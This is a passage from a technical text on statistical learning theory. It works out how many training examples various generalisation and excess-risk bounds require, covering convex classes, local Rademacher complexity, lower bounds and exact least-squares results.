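As before, d is the pseudo-dimension of the loss class. Once n exceeds d, both terms fall steadily as n grows. There is therefore a single crossing point, and every larger sample also meets the target. Rearranging gives

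n ≥ (M²/ε²)·(√(2d·ln(en/d)) + √(ln(1/δ)/2))².

This must still be solved for n, because n also appears on the right. It appears there only inside a logarithm, which changes slowly, so a rough guess for n on the right gives a fairly good value on the left. Putting that value back in on the right gives a better one.

### Solving by repeated substitution

With d = 10, M = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, we start from a guess of n = 1,000 examples. Then ln(en/d) = 1 + ln 100 = 5.605, and the first square root is √(20 × 5.605) = 10.588. The second is √(ln 20/2) = 1.224, which doesn't depend on n. Squaring their sum gives 139.5, and dividing by ε² = 0.01 gives 13,952. The remaining steps repeat this calculation with each new value of n.

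| Step | n put in | ln(en/d) | n that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.605 | 13,952 |
| 2 | 13,952 | 8.241 | 19,774 |
| 3 | 19,774 | 8.590 | 20,537 |
| 4 | 20,537 | 8.627 | 20,620 |
| 5 | 20,620 | 8.631 | 20,629 |
| 6 | 20,629 | 8.632 | 20,630 |

From the second step on, each step removes roughly nine-tenths of the remaining error. An analyst who starts too low and stops early gets a sample that is slightly too small. Starting too high is safer. From a guess of one million, the steps give sample sizes of 29,048, 21,377 and 20,708, all of which are large enough.

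*Sample and Model Complexity* (Chan, 2020) applies the same method to a looser bound for yes-or-no rules, with d = 3 and ε = δ = 0.1. Starting from a guess of 1,000 examples, the method gives 21,193 and then about 30,000. The bound used here gives about 6,900 for the same values. Both sample sizes are sufficient, and they differ only because of the proofs behind the bounds. For the first case above, with d = 10, the classical bound of the previous section gives about 89,900 examples instead of 20,630.

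### How the number grows

A formula with n on only one side is less exact but shows how the requirement grows. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a lemma for deriving such a formula: if a ≥ 1 and b > 0, then any x ≥ 4a·ln(2a) + 2b also satisfies x ≥ a·ln x + b.

To apply it, note that the square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares. It is therefore enough that

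n ≥ (M²/ε²)·(4d·ln(en/d) + ln(1/δ)).

Dividing by d and writing x for n/d puts this in the form of the lemma, with a = 4M²/ε². The result is that

n = (M²/ε²)·(16d·ln(8M²/ε²) + 8d + 2·ln(1/δ))

examples are enough. Apart from constants, the requirement thus grows like

(M²/ε²)·(d·ln(M/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

The explicit formula gives about 115,600 examples in the first case, more than five times the result of the substitution. The formula is useful for seeing the order of growth, but iterating is better for getting a specific number.

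The table gives the iterated values for M = 1.

| Dimension d | Target ε | Failure probability δ | Examples n | Examples per unit of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20,630 | 2,063 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 22,710 | 2,271 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 180,170 | 1,802 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 95,910 | 9,591 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3,152,000 | 315,200 |

Increasing the dimension d from 10 to 100 multiplies the required number of examples n by 8.7. The complexity term depends on n and d only through the ratio n/d, so if it were the only term, n would be exactly proportional to d. The confidence term does not depend on d, and it shrinks as n grows. It takes up 0.0085 of the permitted 0.1 when d is 10 but only 0.0029 when d is 100, so the complexity term can be slightly larger.

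Halving ε requires 4.6 times as many examples. A factor of 4 comes from the square roots, since both terms fall like 1/√n. The rest comes from the logarithm, which rises from 8.6 to 10.2 because the larger sample allows more patterns. Dividing ε by 10 requires 153 times as many examples, compared with 100 times from the square roots alone.

Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the required sample size by only 10 per cent, because the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which makes the sample size grow with ln(1/δ). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also give a shorter proof using Markov's inequality, a much cruder limit on how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average. The sample size from that proof grows with 1/δ², so the same change in δ would multiply it by more than 2,500.

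The bound is uninformative for small samples. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the added terms exceed 1 until n reaches 84, but the risk can never exceed 1 when the loss is between 0 and 1. Even a margin of 0.1 is wide for many regressions. If the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, predicting 0.5 for every case gives a mean squared error of only 1/12, or about 0.083.

The inequality also gives the largest dimension that a given sample supports. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 10,000 examples are enough for a loss class of dimension up to 4, and a million are enough for dimension up to 576.

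### A regression with ten inputs

For the previous section's regression on ten inputs with an intercept, the half-space limit of d = 102 gives about 183,700 examples for a target error of 0.1. The contraction lemma lowers this to about 96,100. Wrongly setting d to 11, the number of coefficients, would give about 22,500.

A cruder argument gives a smaller requirement than either valid figure. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a computer stores each coefficient in a fixed number of bits, often 64, so a model with k coefficients has at most 2⁶⁴ᵏ distinct versions. The bound for finite classes then applies. For k = 11 the logarithm of the count is about 488, and the requirement is

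n ≥ (488 + ln 20)/(2 × 0.1²) ≈ 24,550.

They object that this "discretization trick" makes the answer depend on how a particular machine represents numbers. With 32-bit coefficients, the answer would be about 12,350, although the regression is practically the same. Still, the comparison shows how much of the 96,100 comes from the VC argument's constants and logarithm. Determining how few examples any method could manage with requires lower bounds instead.

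### When the training error is zero

The relative bound allows a much smaller sample if the model fits the training data exactly. With M = 1 its margin is then E, and setting E equal to ε gives

n = (4/ε)·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)).

For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, repeated substitution converges to about 3,150 examples, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. The reduction grows as ε shrinks, because the requirement is now proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², apart from the logarithm. For ε = 0.01, the requirement is about 41,900 examples instead of 3.15 million. As in the previous section, d is Vapnik's own dimension.

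For a positive empirical risk R̂, a risk of R̂ + ε satisfies the relative bound with equality when E = ε²/(R̂ + ε). The requirement becomes

n = (4(R̂ + ε)/ε²)·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)).

With ε = 0.1, this is about 5,010 examples when the empirical risk R̂ is 0.05 and 10,960 when it is 0.2. If R̂ is much larger than ε, the number of examples again grows as 1/ε².

R̂ is unknown until the analyst has collected the data and fitted the model, which makes planning difficult. An analyst who plans for a training error of 0.05 and then finds 0.2 still has a valid guarantee, but its margin is wider than planned. The first bound avoids this problem because its margin does not depend on the fit.

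### Three targets for the same ε

"An error of at most 0.1" can refer to any of three quantities:

- the generalisation gap, R(f̂) − R̂(f̂), which is how far the training error understates the risk;
- the excess risk, R(f̂) − R(f_F), which is how much worse the chosen predictor is than the best in the class;
- the total risk, R(f̂), which is the expected loss on a new case.

The sample sizes in the table guarantee only a small generalisation gap, which can be very different from the excess risk. The 1,000 worthless rules from the first section all have a risk of one half, so each has an excess risk of zero. But if the chosen rule is right on all ten examples, its generalisation gap is one half.

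The usual route to a small excess risk needs a bound in both directions. Suppose that risk and empirical risk differ by at most ε/2, in either direction, for every predictor in the class. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(f_F) + ε/2 ≤ R(f_F) + ε.

The first step applies the bound to the chosen predictor f̂, and the last applies it to the best predictor. The middle step holds because, under ERM, f̂ has the smallest empirical risk. If the optimisation stops at an empirical risk η above the minimum, the excess risk can also be larger by η.

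The excess risk can be up to twice the largest gap between empirical and true risk, so the gap must be kept to half the target excess risk. For a finite class, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's sample size for ERM is exactly four times their sample size for uniform convergence. For an infinite class, the logarithm in the bound makes the factor slightly larger than four. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 divided equally between the two directions, the requirement is about 97,750 examples.

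Most of that increase is avoidable. About 25,670 examples are enough with the excess-risk bound from the previous section, which applies the whole-class bound only to f̂. The factor of two then applies only to the confidence term, which is small. The larger sample of 97,750 also gives an estimate of the risk of every predictor in the class to within 0.05.

More examples reduce only the excess risk, so a small total risk may be impossible at any sample size. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a noisy x², the risk cannot fall below about 0.0156, so the line cannot meet a target of 0.012. A quadratic can meet that target once its excess risk is below 0.002, but no model can reach 0.009, because the noise alone contributes 0.01.

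Vapnik's definition of consistency for ERM reflects this limit. It requires that, as n grows, both the risk and the empirical risk of the chosen predictor converge to the lowest risk in the class, which can be far from zero.

The training error can reveal that a class is too poor, and the test does not involve the dimension. The empirical risk of f̂ is at most that of f_F, which by Hoeffding's inequality is unlikely to be far above its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

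R(f_F) ≥ R̂(f̂) − M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose M = 1 and a least-squares fit to 1,000 examples has a training error of 0.15. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, the best predictor in the class has a risk of at least 0.111. An analyst who needs a total risk of 0.1 would do better with a richer class or more informative inputs than with more examples of the same kind.

If the training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the total risk, and the excess risk cannot exceed it. The 3,150 examples from the relative bound are therefore enough to meet all three targets.

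### The units of the loss

The sample size depends on M and ε only through their ratio. Suppose a model predicts house prices and can be wrong by at most 500,000 dollars. Under squared loss, M is 2.5 × 10¹¹ squared dollars, and a target ε of one-tenth of M is 2.5 × 10¹⁰. If prices are recorded in thousands of dollars instead, M becomes 250,000 and ε becomes 25,000. Both shrink by a factor of a million, so the requirement for d = 10 is still 20,630 examples. A value of ε therefore means little without the value of M.

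Squared units also make a target look stricter than it is. If the training error were zero, a margin of one-tenth of M would guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 158,000 dollars. Halving that to 79,000 dollars means dividing ε by four, and the first bound then requires about 436,000 examples, 21 times as many. Apart from the logarithm, the number of examples required grows with the inverse fourth power of the root-mean-square error.

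If the largest possible error doubles to a million dollars while the target in squared dollars stays the same, M is four times as large and the requirement again rises to 436,000 examples. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds and The Role of Domain Knowledge in Learning* (2023) warns against limiting the coefficients to some very large constant, a common way to get a finite M for linear regression. The limit on the squared loss then grows with the square of that constant, and the required sample size grows with its fourth power. The paper recommends bounds designed for unbounded losses instead.

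### Examples per unit of VC dimension

A common rule of thumb is to use ten examples per unit of VC dimension. Abu-Mostafa's lecture slides start from the classical bound on the probability of a large gap, which without its constants is nᵈ·e⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension. Keeping this product at a small value as d increases requires n to grow roughly in proportion to d.

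The argument supports making the number of examples proportional to d, but not the factor of ten. For d = 30, the simplified product falls to 0.05 at about 154 examples, or five per unit of d. But the exponent in the actual bound is −ε²n/8, which is −n/800 for ε = 0.1. That constant alone makes the exponential decay 800 times more slowly. Chan states the same rule directly after the calculation that produced 30,000 examples for d = 3, where the rule would require only 30.

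In a footnote to his 1999 overview, Vapnik calls a sample small if n/d, the ratio of examples to VC dimension, is below about 20. The footnote belongs to a discussion of when minimising the training error is a sound strategy. A small training error implies a small risk only when the sample is large, so for small samples Vapnik recommends controlling the dimension of the class along with the training error. He does not attach a target error to the threshold.

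The bounds themselves give almost no guarantee at either ratio. The table uses d = 10, M = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Examples per unit of d | Examples n | First bound's margin | Relative bound's margin, R̂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 2,063 | 20,630 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With 20 examples per unit, the relative bound's margin is still above 1, so it guarantees nothing even for a perfect fit.

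The rules of thumb look more sensible for ordinary least squares when the true relation is linear in the model's k coefficients. The average training error is then lower than the average error on fresh labels by 2k/n times the noise variance, according to the exact formulas in the first section. This difference is 20 per cent of the noise variance with ten examples per coefficient and 10 per cent with twenty. But those formulas describe an average over samples, assume that the model is correct, and use the number of coefficients instead of the dimension of the loss class.

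The number of examples needed per unit of d depends on ε, so no fixed ratio can replace the calculation. In the table of sample sizes, this number rises from about 2,000 for a target of 0.1 to over 300,000 for a target of 0.01. It depends much less on d, falling only from 2,063 to 1,802 as d goes from 10 to 100 for a target of 0.1. For fixed M, ε and δ, a ratio calculated for one class is therefore a reasonable first guess for another, and one or two rounds of substitution will correct it.

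## When do fewer examples suffice, and what is the minimum?

The sample sizes in the previous section grow roughly as 1/ε² unless the model fits the training data almost perfectly. For excess risk under squared loss, the required number of examples often grows much more slowly. If the model class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, about d/ε examples can be enough even when the labels are noisy. Linear models form a convex class.

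### Two constants or all of them

Suppose there are no inputs, and the outcome y is 1 with unknown probability q and 0 otherwise. A predictor is then a constant b, with risk (b − q)² + q(1 − q).

First let the class contain only the constants 0 and 1. If the outcome is 1 with probability q, their risks are q and 1 − q, so the wrong choice has an excess risk of |2q − 1|. ERM picks whichever outcome was more frequent in the sample. If q is slightly above 0.505, choosing 0 gives an excess risk slightly above 0.01. The fraction of ones in the sample has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. To keep the probability of the wrong choice to at most 5 per cent, the 0.005 gap between q and one half must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 27,000 examples.

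Now let b be any number from 0 to 1. ERM then chooses the sample mean, whose excess risk is its squared distance from q. The expected excess risk is q(1 − q)/n, which is at most 1/(4n), so 25 examples are enough to bring it to 0.01 or less.

The figure of 27,000 is based on a criterion of 95 per cent confidence, and the figure of 25 only on a small average. The table applies both criteria to both classes, using the normal approximation except for the averages of the sample mean.

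| Target | Only 0 and 1 | Any constant from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected excess risk of 0.01 | about 290 | 25 |
| Excess risk of 0.01 with 95% confidence | about 27,000 | about 100 |
| Expected excess risk of 0.001 | about 29,000 | 250 |
| Excess risk of 0.001 with 95% confidence | about 2.7 million | about 960 |

By either criterion, making the target ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many examples for the two constants and ten times as many for the full range. The full range is easier to learn from, although it contains the two constants. It also has a lower minimum risk, so the two columns measure excess risk relative to different minimums.

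### Why the variance shrinks with the excess risk

In a convex class, a predictor with almost the lowest risk makes almost the same predictions as the best one. Their losses then differ little on any example, so a small sample is enough to compare them.

To make this exact, let labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, and write the excess loss of f on one example as

h = (f(x) − y)² − (f_F(x) − y)² = (f(x) − f_F(x))·(f(x) + f_F(x) − 2y).

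The mean of h is the excess risk of f. The second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the variance of h is at most 4·E[(f − f_F)²].

Convexity limits this squared distance. The class contains every mixture f_F + t(f − f_F) with t between 0 and 1, and the risk of the mixture is

R(f_F) + 2t·E[(f − f_F)(f_F − y)] + t²·E[(f − f_F)²].

Since f_F has the lowest risk in the class, this expression cannot fall as t rises from 0, and the coefficient of t must therefore be zero or positive. At t = 1 the expression is R(f). Dropping the middle term gives

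E[(f − f_F)²] ≤ R(f) − R(f_F),

and therefore Var(h) ≤ 4·(R(f) − R(f_F)).

No such inequality holds for the class containing only the constants 0 and 1. At q = 1/2 the two constants have equal risk, but their losses differ by 1 on every example. The excess loss therefore has mean 0 and variance 1, so no multiple of its mean can bound its variance.

Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that uses the variance, turns the inequality into a sample size. The calculation is simplest for N predictors that include f\*, the function giving the average y at each x. A finite class is not convex, but the coefficient of t is then exactly zero and the variance bound still holds. Let r be the excess risk of the predictor that ERM chooses. Its average excess loss on the training data is zero or negative, because no predictor fits those data better. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

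r ≤ √(8r·ln(N/δ)/n) + 2·ln(N/δ)/(3n).

Solving for r gives r ≤ 9.3·ln(N/δ)/n. For 1,000 predictors, δ = 0.05 and a target of 0.01, about 9,200 examples are enough. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 134,000.

Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, proved the corresponding result for infinite classes. For a convex class with finite pseudo-dimension, the number of examples grows as (1/ε)·(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

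### Local Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher complexity in the earlier proof covers the whole class, including predictors so poor that ERM would almost never choose them. *Local Rademacher complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) measures it only over the predictors close to f_F.

For a linear model with k coefficients, the Rademacher complexity of the members within squared distance s of f_F is at most √(ks/n). The argument then repeats one step, leaving out constants. If the excess risk of the fitted model is at most r, then by convexity the model lies within squared distance r of f_F. The sampling error in comparing predictors that close is at most about √(kr/n), so the excess risk is also below this bound, which replaces r in the next repetition.

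If k/n = 0.001 and r starts at 1, replacing r with √(kr/n) gives 0.032. Repeating the step gives 0.0056, then 0.0024, then 0.0015. The values converge to the fixed point r = k/n = 0.001, whereas a single round gives only the slow rate of √(k/n). Bartlett and colleagues bound the excess risk by a multiple of this fixed point plus a term proportional to ln(1/δ)/n.

The multiple in their theorem is 705 divided by the constant that relates squared distance to excess risk. That constant is 1 here, so the multiple is 705. They write that there is no reason to think their constants are optimal. With k = 10 coefficients, 705k/n falls below 0.1 only when the number of examples, n, exceeds 70,500, so in this form the theorem helps mainly with small target errors.

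A fast rate also does not apply to the generalisation gap. Much of the noise in the labels affects f and f_F equally and cancels in the excess loss, but it remains in the training error. If an outcome has q = 0.2, the sample mean of 25 observations has an expected excess risk of 0.0064, while its training error typically differs from its true risk by about 0.05. An analyst can therefore have an almost optimal predictor but know its risk much less precisely.

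Rates between 1/√n and 1/n are also possible. If the variance of the excess loss is at most a multiple of r^β, for some β between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives r of order (d/n)^(1/(2 − β)). With β = 1/2, the excess risk falls as n^(−2/3). Grünwald and Mehta (2020) review such "easiness conditions" in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* and give the general form, whose exponent is between 1/2 and 1 in practically all cases of interest.

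### Classes that are not convex

Many useful classes are not convex. For example, the class of neural networks with one hidden layer of five threshold units is not convex, because the average of two such networks can need ten units. Lee and colleagues claimed in their 1998 paper that every nonconvex class requires at least order ln(1/δ)/ε² examples if the method must output a member of the class.

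Mendelson and Williamson (2002), in *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*, found a gap in the proof, and Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (2008), in *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"*, withdrew the general claim. The lower bound still holds for finite-dimensional classes and for any class that is nonconvex on some finite set of inputs. These cases include all the examples in the original paper, such as combinations of a fixed number of threshold units.

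Mendelson (2008), in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, traces the slow rate to targets that have two best predictors in the class, as q = 1/2 does in the example with only 0 and 1. Moving such a target towards one of the two by an amount of order 1/√n makes that one better, but ERM still often chooses the other. The resulting excess risk is of order 1/√n, however small the class is.

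The hardest target changes with the sample size n. With only the constants 0 and 1, the expected excess risk is largest when q differs from one half by about 0.375/√n. For any fixed q other than one half, the probability of choosing the wrong constant falls quickly as n grows. If q = 0.6, it is below three in a billion after 1,000 examples. Mendelson and Williamson showed that fast rates hold for most targets even in nonconvex classes. The result depends on how far the target is from those with more than one best predictor, which an analyst rarely knows in advance.

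The variance bound holds without convexity if the class contains f\*. Lee (1996), in *Agnostic Learning and Single Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, compares this case with learning when f\* may lie outside the class, and finds that nonconvexity can make the latter harder. A nonconvex class can also be replaced by its convex hull, which adds all the missing averages. In the example, this means replacing the two constants with the whole interval between them. For a class of finite pseudo-dimension, Lee and colleagues (1998) show that learning from the hull can improve the approximation with little increase in the required sample.

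### How few examples could any method manage with?

The results so far are upper bounds, which give a sufficient number of examples. A lower bound gives a number below which every method fails on some distribution.

For the 0/1 outcome, the minimum for an expected excess risk of 0.01 is exactly 16 examples. One method that achieves this adds two imaginary zeros and two imaginary ones to the sample before taking the mean. With 16 real observations, the estimate has variance 0.04q(1 − q) and squared bias 0.01(1 − 2q)², which add up to 0.01 for every q. A classical result of decision theory shows that no other method has a smaller worst-case risk with 16 examples. The plain mean needs 25 examples, so it is close to the best possible.

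For richer classes, the standard lower bound starts from a set of d points that the class shatters. In the *realisable* case, where some member of the class fits every label exactly, the construction puts probability 1 − 8ε on one point and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. Each of these rare points gets its label from a fair coin toss. Because the class shatters the set, some member matches whatever labels come up.

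If a rare point is missing from the sample, the sample provides no information about its label. The best prediction there is 1/2, with a squared loss of 1/4. The expected risk is therefore 2ε times the average fraction of rare points missing from the sample, and it falls to ε only when the sample includes half of them on average. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, each rare point has probability 0.0089, so reaching ε takes 78 examples. This calculation averages over the coin tosses, so for any method, at least one fixed labelling gives an expected risk at least as high as the average.

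In general, this construction, which goes back to Ehrenfeucht and colleagues in 1989, gives a minimum of about 0.087(d − 1)/ε examples. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the minimum is about 78, while the relative bound of the previous section required about 41,900 examples for a risk of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. The two bounds grow in the same way apart from the logarithm, but the upper bound is more than 500 times as large for these values.

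In the *agnostic* case, the labels can follow any distribution. Suppose the d shattered points are equally likely, and the label at each is the toss of a slightly biased coin, with the direction of the bias unknown. Each point then repeats the earlier problem of choosing between 0 and 1, but with about n/d examples instead of n. The expected excess risk was up to 0.17/√n in that problem, so here it is up to about 0.17·√(d/n). Reducing it to ε therefore requires about 0.029d/ε² examples, or 2,900 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01.

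This minimum applies to classification, and to regression under absolute loss, where either 0 or 1 is always at least as good a prediction as any value between them. Under squared loss it applies only to *proper* methods, which must output a member of the class, and only if the class is not convex. If predictions at each of the ten points can take any value from 0 to 1, averaging the labels at each point needs only about d/(4ε) examples, which is 250 here.

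Noise-free labels do not guarantee a fast rate if the function that produces them lies outside the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for yes-or-no labels. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter K, the largest number of inputs on which two members of the class disagree. If K is infinite, some classes still need on the order of d/ε² examples. If K is finite, the upper bound is K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε, leaving out logarithms and the confidence level, and for some classes no method does better. For d = 10 and K = 10,000 this is 100/ε, compared with 10/ε in the realisable case and 10/ε² in the agnostic one.

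### Removing the logarithm

The agnostic minimum grows as d/ε², whereas the first bound of the earlier sections gives (d/ε²)·ln(1/ε). The extra logarithm comes from the proof. Ben-David and colleagues credit Michel Talagrand's 1994 work with showing, by a method called *chaining*, that ERM needs only order d/ε² examples.

The earlier proof applied Massart's lemma to all the patterns of losses at once, although patterns that differ on only a few examples tend to match random signs about equally well. Chaining first groups the patterns coarsely around a few representatives, then refines the grouping in steps. Each step moves a pattern's representative half as far as the step before.

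After j halvings, a class of dimension d needs at most about (C·2ʲ)ᵈ representatives, for some constant C, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to d·j. Apart from constants, step j contributes its length, 2⁻ʲ, times √(dj/n). The lengths shrink much faster than √j grows, so the sum over all steps is a constant times √(d/n) for every n.

For d = 10 and a target error of 0.1, the logarithm that chaining removes is 8.6. A chaining bound with a large constant can therefore require more examples than the original bound at these values, and requires fewer only as ε shrinks.

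### The exact answer for Gaussian least squares

With stronger assumptions, the requirement for linear regression has an exact formula. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the true relation is linear in p coefficients without an intercept, and the noise has variance σ². Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the expected excess risk of least squares as

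σ²p/(n − p − 1).

The formula is easy to check for a single coefficient. Given the inputs, the estimate has variance σ²/Σxᵢ². For standard Gaussian inputs, the average of 1/Σxᵢ² is 1/(n − 2), so the average variance is σ²/(n − 2).

With p = 10 and a target of 0.1σ², solving 10/(n − 11) = 0.1 gives n = 111 examples. At n = 50 the excess risk is 0.26σ². The first section's formula, which assumes fresh labels at the same inputs, would give 0.20σ². New inputs are harder to predict because some fall in directions that the sample covers poorly. Meeting the target with 95 per cent confidence, rather than on average, takes about 200 examples.

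Mourtada also proves that if the coefficients can be anything, no estimator here has a smaller worst-case expected excess risk than least squares. That risk is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1) for any distribution of the inputs. The same target therefore requires at least 109 examples whatever the distribution, which makes Gaussian inputs almost the easiest possible.

The proof uses *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point's label affects the fitted value at that point. The leverages of n + 1 points add up to p, so a new point has an average leverage of p/(n + 1). A new point with leverage ℓ contributes σ²ℓ/(1 − ℓ) to the worst-case risk. This function curves upwards, so uneven leverages can only raise the average contribution, and substituting p/(n + 1) for ℓ gives the lower bound.

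Some input distributions are far worse. Suppose one of the ten inputs is an indicator that equals 1 in 1 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. With 111 examples, there is about a one in three chance that the indicator is 0 in all of them. The data then contain no information about its coefficient. Because that coefficient could be arbitrarily large, the worst-case expected excess risk is infinite. Mourtada rules this out by assuming that the inputs rarely lie near any fixed hyperplane. With a further condition on very large inputs, the expected excess risk is close to σ²p/n when p is small relative to n, even if the true relation is not linear.

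### What the distribution-free bound pays for

Comparing 111 examples with the VC requirement requires a common scale. If the losses are at most M = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, then σ² = 0.04 and the target 0.1σ² is 0.004. With 10 coefficients and δ = 0.05, the bound from the contraction lemma requires about 91 million examples to keep the generalisation gap below 0.004. The comparison is approximate because Gaussian inputs do not strictly fit a bounded loss.

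The table divides the difference into steps. The middle rows leave out constants and logarithms.

| Calculation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Contraction bound, 95% confidence | about 91 million |
| p·M²/ε² | 625,000 |
| p·M/ε | 2,500 |
| p·σ²/ε | 100 |
| Exact formula for Gaussian inputs | 111 |

The constants and the logarithm account for a factor of about 145. The fast rate reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 250, or by less if the target error is larger. Using the noise variance instead of the largest possible loss reduces it by another factor of 25.

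The VC bound requires a larger sample, but its guarantee covers every distribution with bounded losses and every predictor in the class, and it certifies the risk from the training error. The formula for least squares does none of this, but it is the better guide for an analyst who trusts its assumptions and only wants a predictor close to the best linear one. *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2025) shows that Gaussian-type requirements extend to convex classes and even to heavy-tailed data, if the analyst has rough information about the covariances and replaces ERM with a special procedure.

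### Regression without noise

In the realisable case, regression can need far fewer examples than its dimension suggests. With Gaussian inputs and no noise, ten examples determine ten linear coefficients exactly. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme case, in which a class can have any dimension and still be learnable from one example.

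Suppose the inputs are divided into d groups and each function has one bit, 0 or 1, for each group. The function's value is three quarters of the bit for the input's group, plus a small number below one quarter that encodes all d bits. For d = 3 and the bits 1, 0, 1, the code is (1 + 0 + 1/4)/8 = 0.15625, so the function equals 0.90625 on the first and third groups and 0.15625 on the second. The class shatters d points by a wide margin, because the values can be high or low in any combination. But the digits of any one label are enough to identify the entire function. Noise in the labels would obscure those digits, so the example has no counterpart in the agnostic case.

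Shattering by "above" and "below" is therefore the wrong measure for exact labels, and Attias and colleagues use the *γ-graph dimension* instead. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains a reference function h such that, for every subset of the points, some member of the class differs from h by more than γ at every point in the subset and equals h at the remaining points. For the class with the encoded bits, this dimension is only 1, since any function in the class that equals h at one point is h everywhere. For linear models with k coefficients, it is at most k.

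The γ-graph dimension determines how many examples suffice for every *interpolating* method, meaning one that returns a member of the class that fits all the labels exactly. Error here means the probability that a prediction misses by more than γ. If labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the average absolute error is at most γ plus this probability. In the rest of this section, d is the γ-graph dimension and ε is the target for the probability.

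Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, prove that a single interpolating predictor has an error probability of at most order (d·ln²(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. They remove the ln²(n/d) factor by training three interpolating predictors on separate samples and predicting the median of their three values at each input. The expected error probability is then of order d/n, so order d/ε examples suffice.

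The median of the three predictions is off by more than γ only if at least two of them are. If each predictor has probability q(x) of being off by more than γ at an input x, the median has probability at most 3q(x)² of being off by that much there. For example, if q(x) is 0.1, the probability for the median is at most 0.03.

Squaring also makes the sum over all inputs converge. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that the inputs at level i, where q(x) is near 2⁻ⁱ, have a total probability of at most order i²·2ⁱ·d/n. Each level can therefore contribute i²·d/n to the error of a single predictor, and the total grows with the number of levels. For the median, each level contributes i²·2⁻ⁱ·d/n, and the sum of i²·2⁻ⁱ over all levels is 6.

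Proper methods cannot always match this. Høgsgaard and colleagues construct classes for which every proper method needs at least order (d/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples. Each function in such a class is zero except on d − 1 inputs, where it has a positive value that no other function in the class shares.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs and each function in the class is nonzero on exactly ten of them. The examples are drawn uniformly at random from the 990 inputs where the true function is zero, so every label is zero. A proper method must nevertheless choose ten inputs at which to predict a positive value. It should choose the ten that never occur, but after 2,000 examples about 131 of the other 990 are also missing from the sample. If the method picks at random among the missing inputs, about nine of its ten choices are wrong, and its error probability is about 0.94 per cent.

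Three such predictors trained on separate samples make their mistakes in different places. At almost every input at least two of them predict zero, so their median is also zero. The median's error probability is about 0.03 per cent, while a single predictor trained on all 6,000 examples would still have one of about 0.19 per cent. The median has a lower error because it is *improper*, meaning that it need not belong to the class, so it can be zero nearly everywhere even though no member of the class is.

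This kind of combination cannot improve on order d/ε in general. For every class with d ≥ 2, Høgsgaard and colleagues construct an interpolating method and a distribution for which d/(32ε) examples are too few. This holds for any number of predictors, as long as the combined prediction always equals the prediction of one of them.

Some classes need a different approach. Suppose each function is zero on only √k of k inputs and has its own unique positive value on the rest, where k can be arbitrarily large. If the data come only from the zeros of one function, any finite set of functions from the class is wrong on nearly all of those zeros when k is large enough, and so is any average or median of them. A simple improper rule still works. If some label is positive, the rule returns the function it identifies, and otherwise it predicts zero everywhere. The rule errs only if the sample contains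 no positive label, which is unlikely unless positive labels are rare. About (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples are therefore enough, even though the γ-graph dimension of the class is infinite.

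## What if the VC dimension is infinite?

Bounds based on the pseudo-dimension guarantee nothing when it is infinite, but a class with infinite pseudo-dimension can still be easy to learn. One example is the class of non-decreasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1]. If the labels also lie between 0 and 1, about 1,950 examples are enough to keep the generalisation gap under squared loss below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The earlier linear regression on ten inputs, with only 11 coefficients, required about 96,100 examples.

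The pseudo-dimension is misleading here because it ignores the size of differences. A non-decreasing function can pass above or below each of 1,000 heights independently, but only by tiny amounts that barely affect the loss.

### Shattering with a margin

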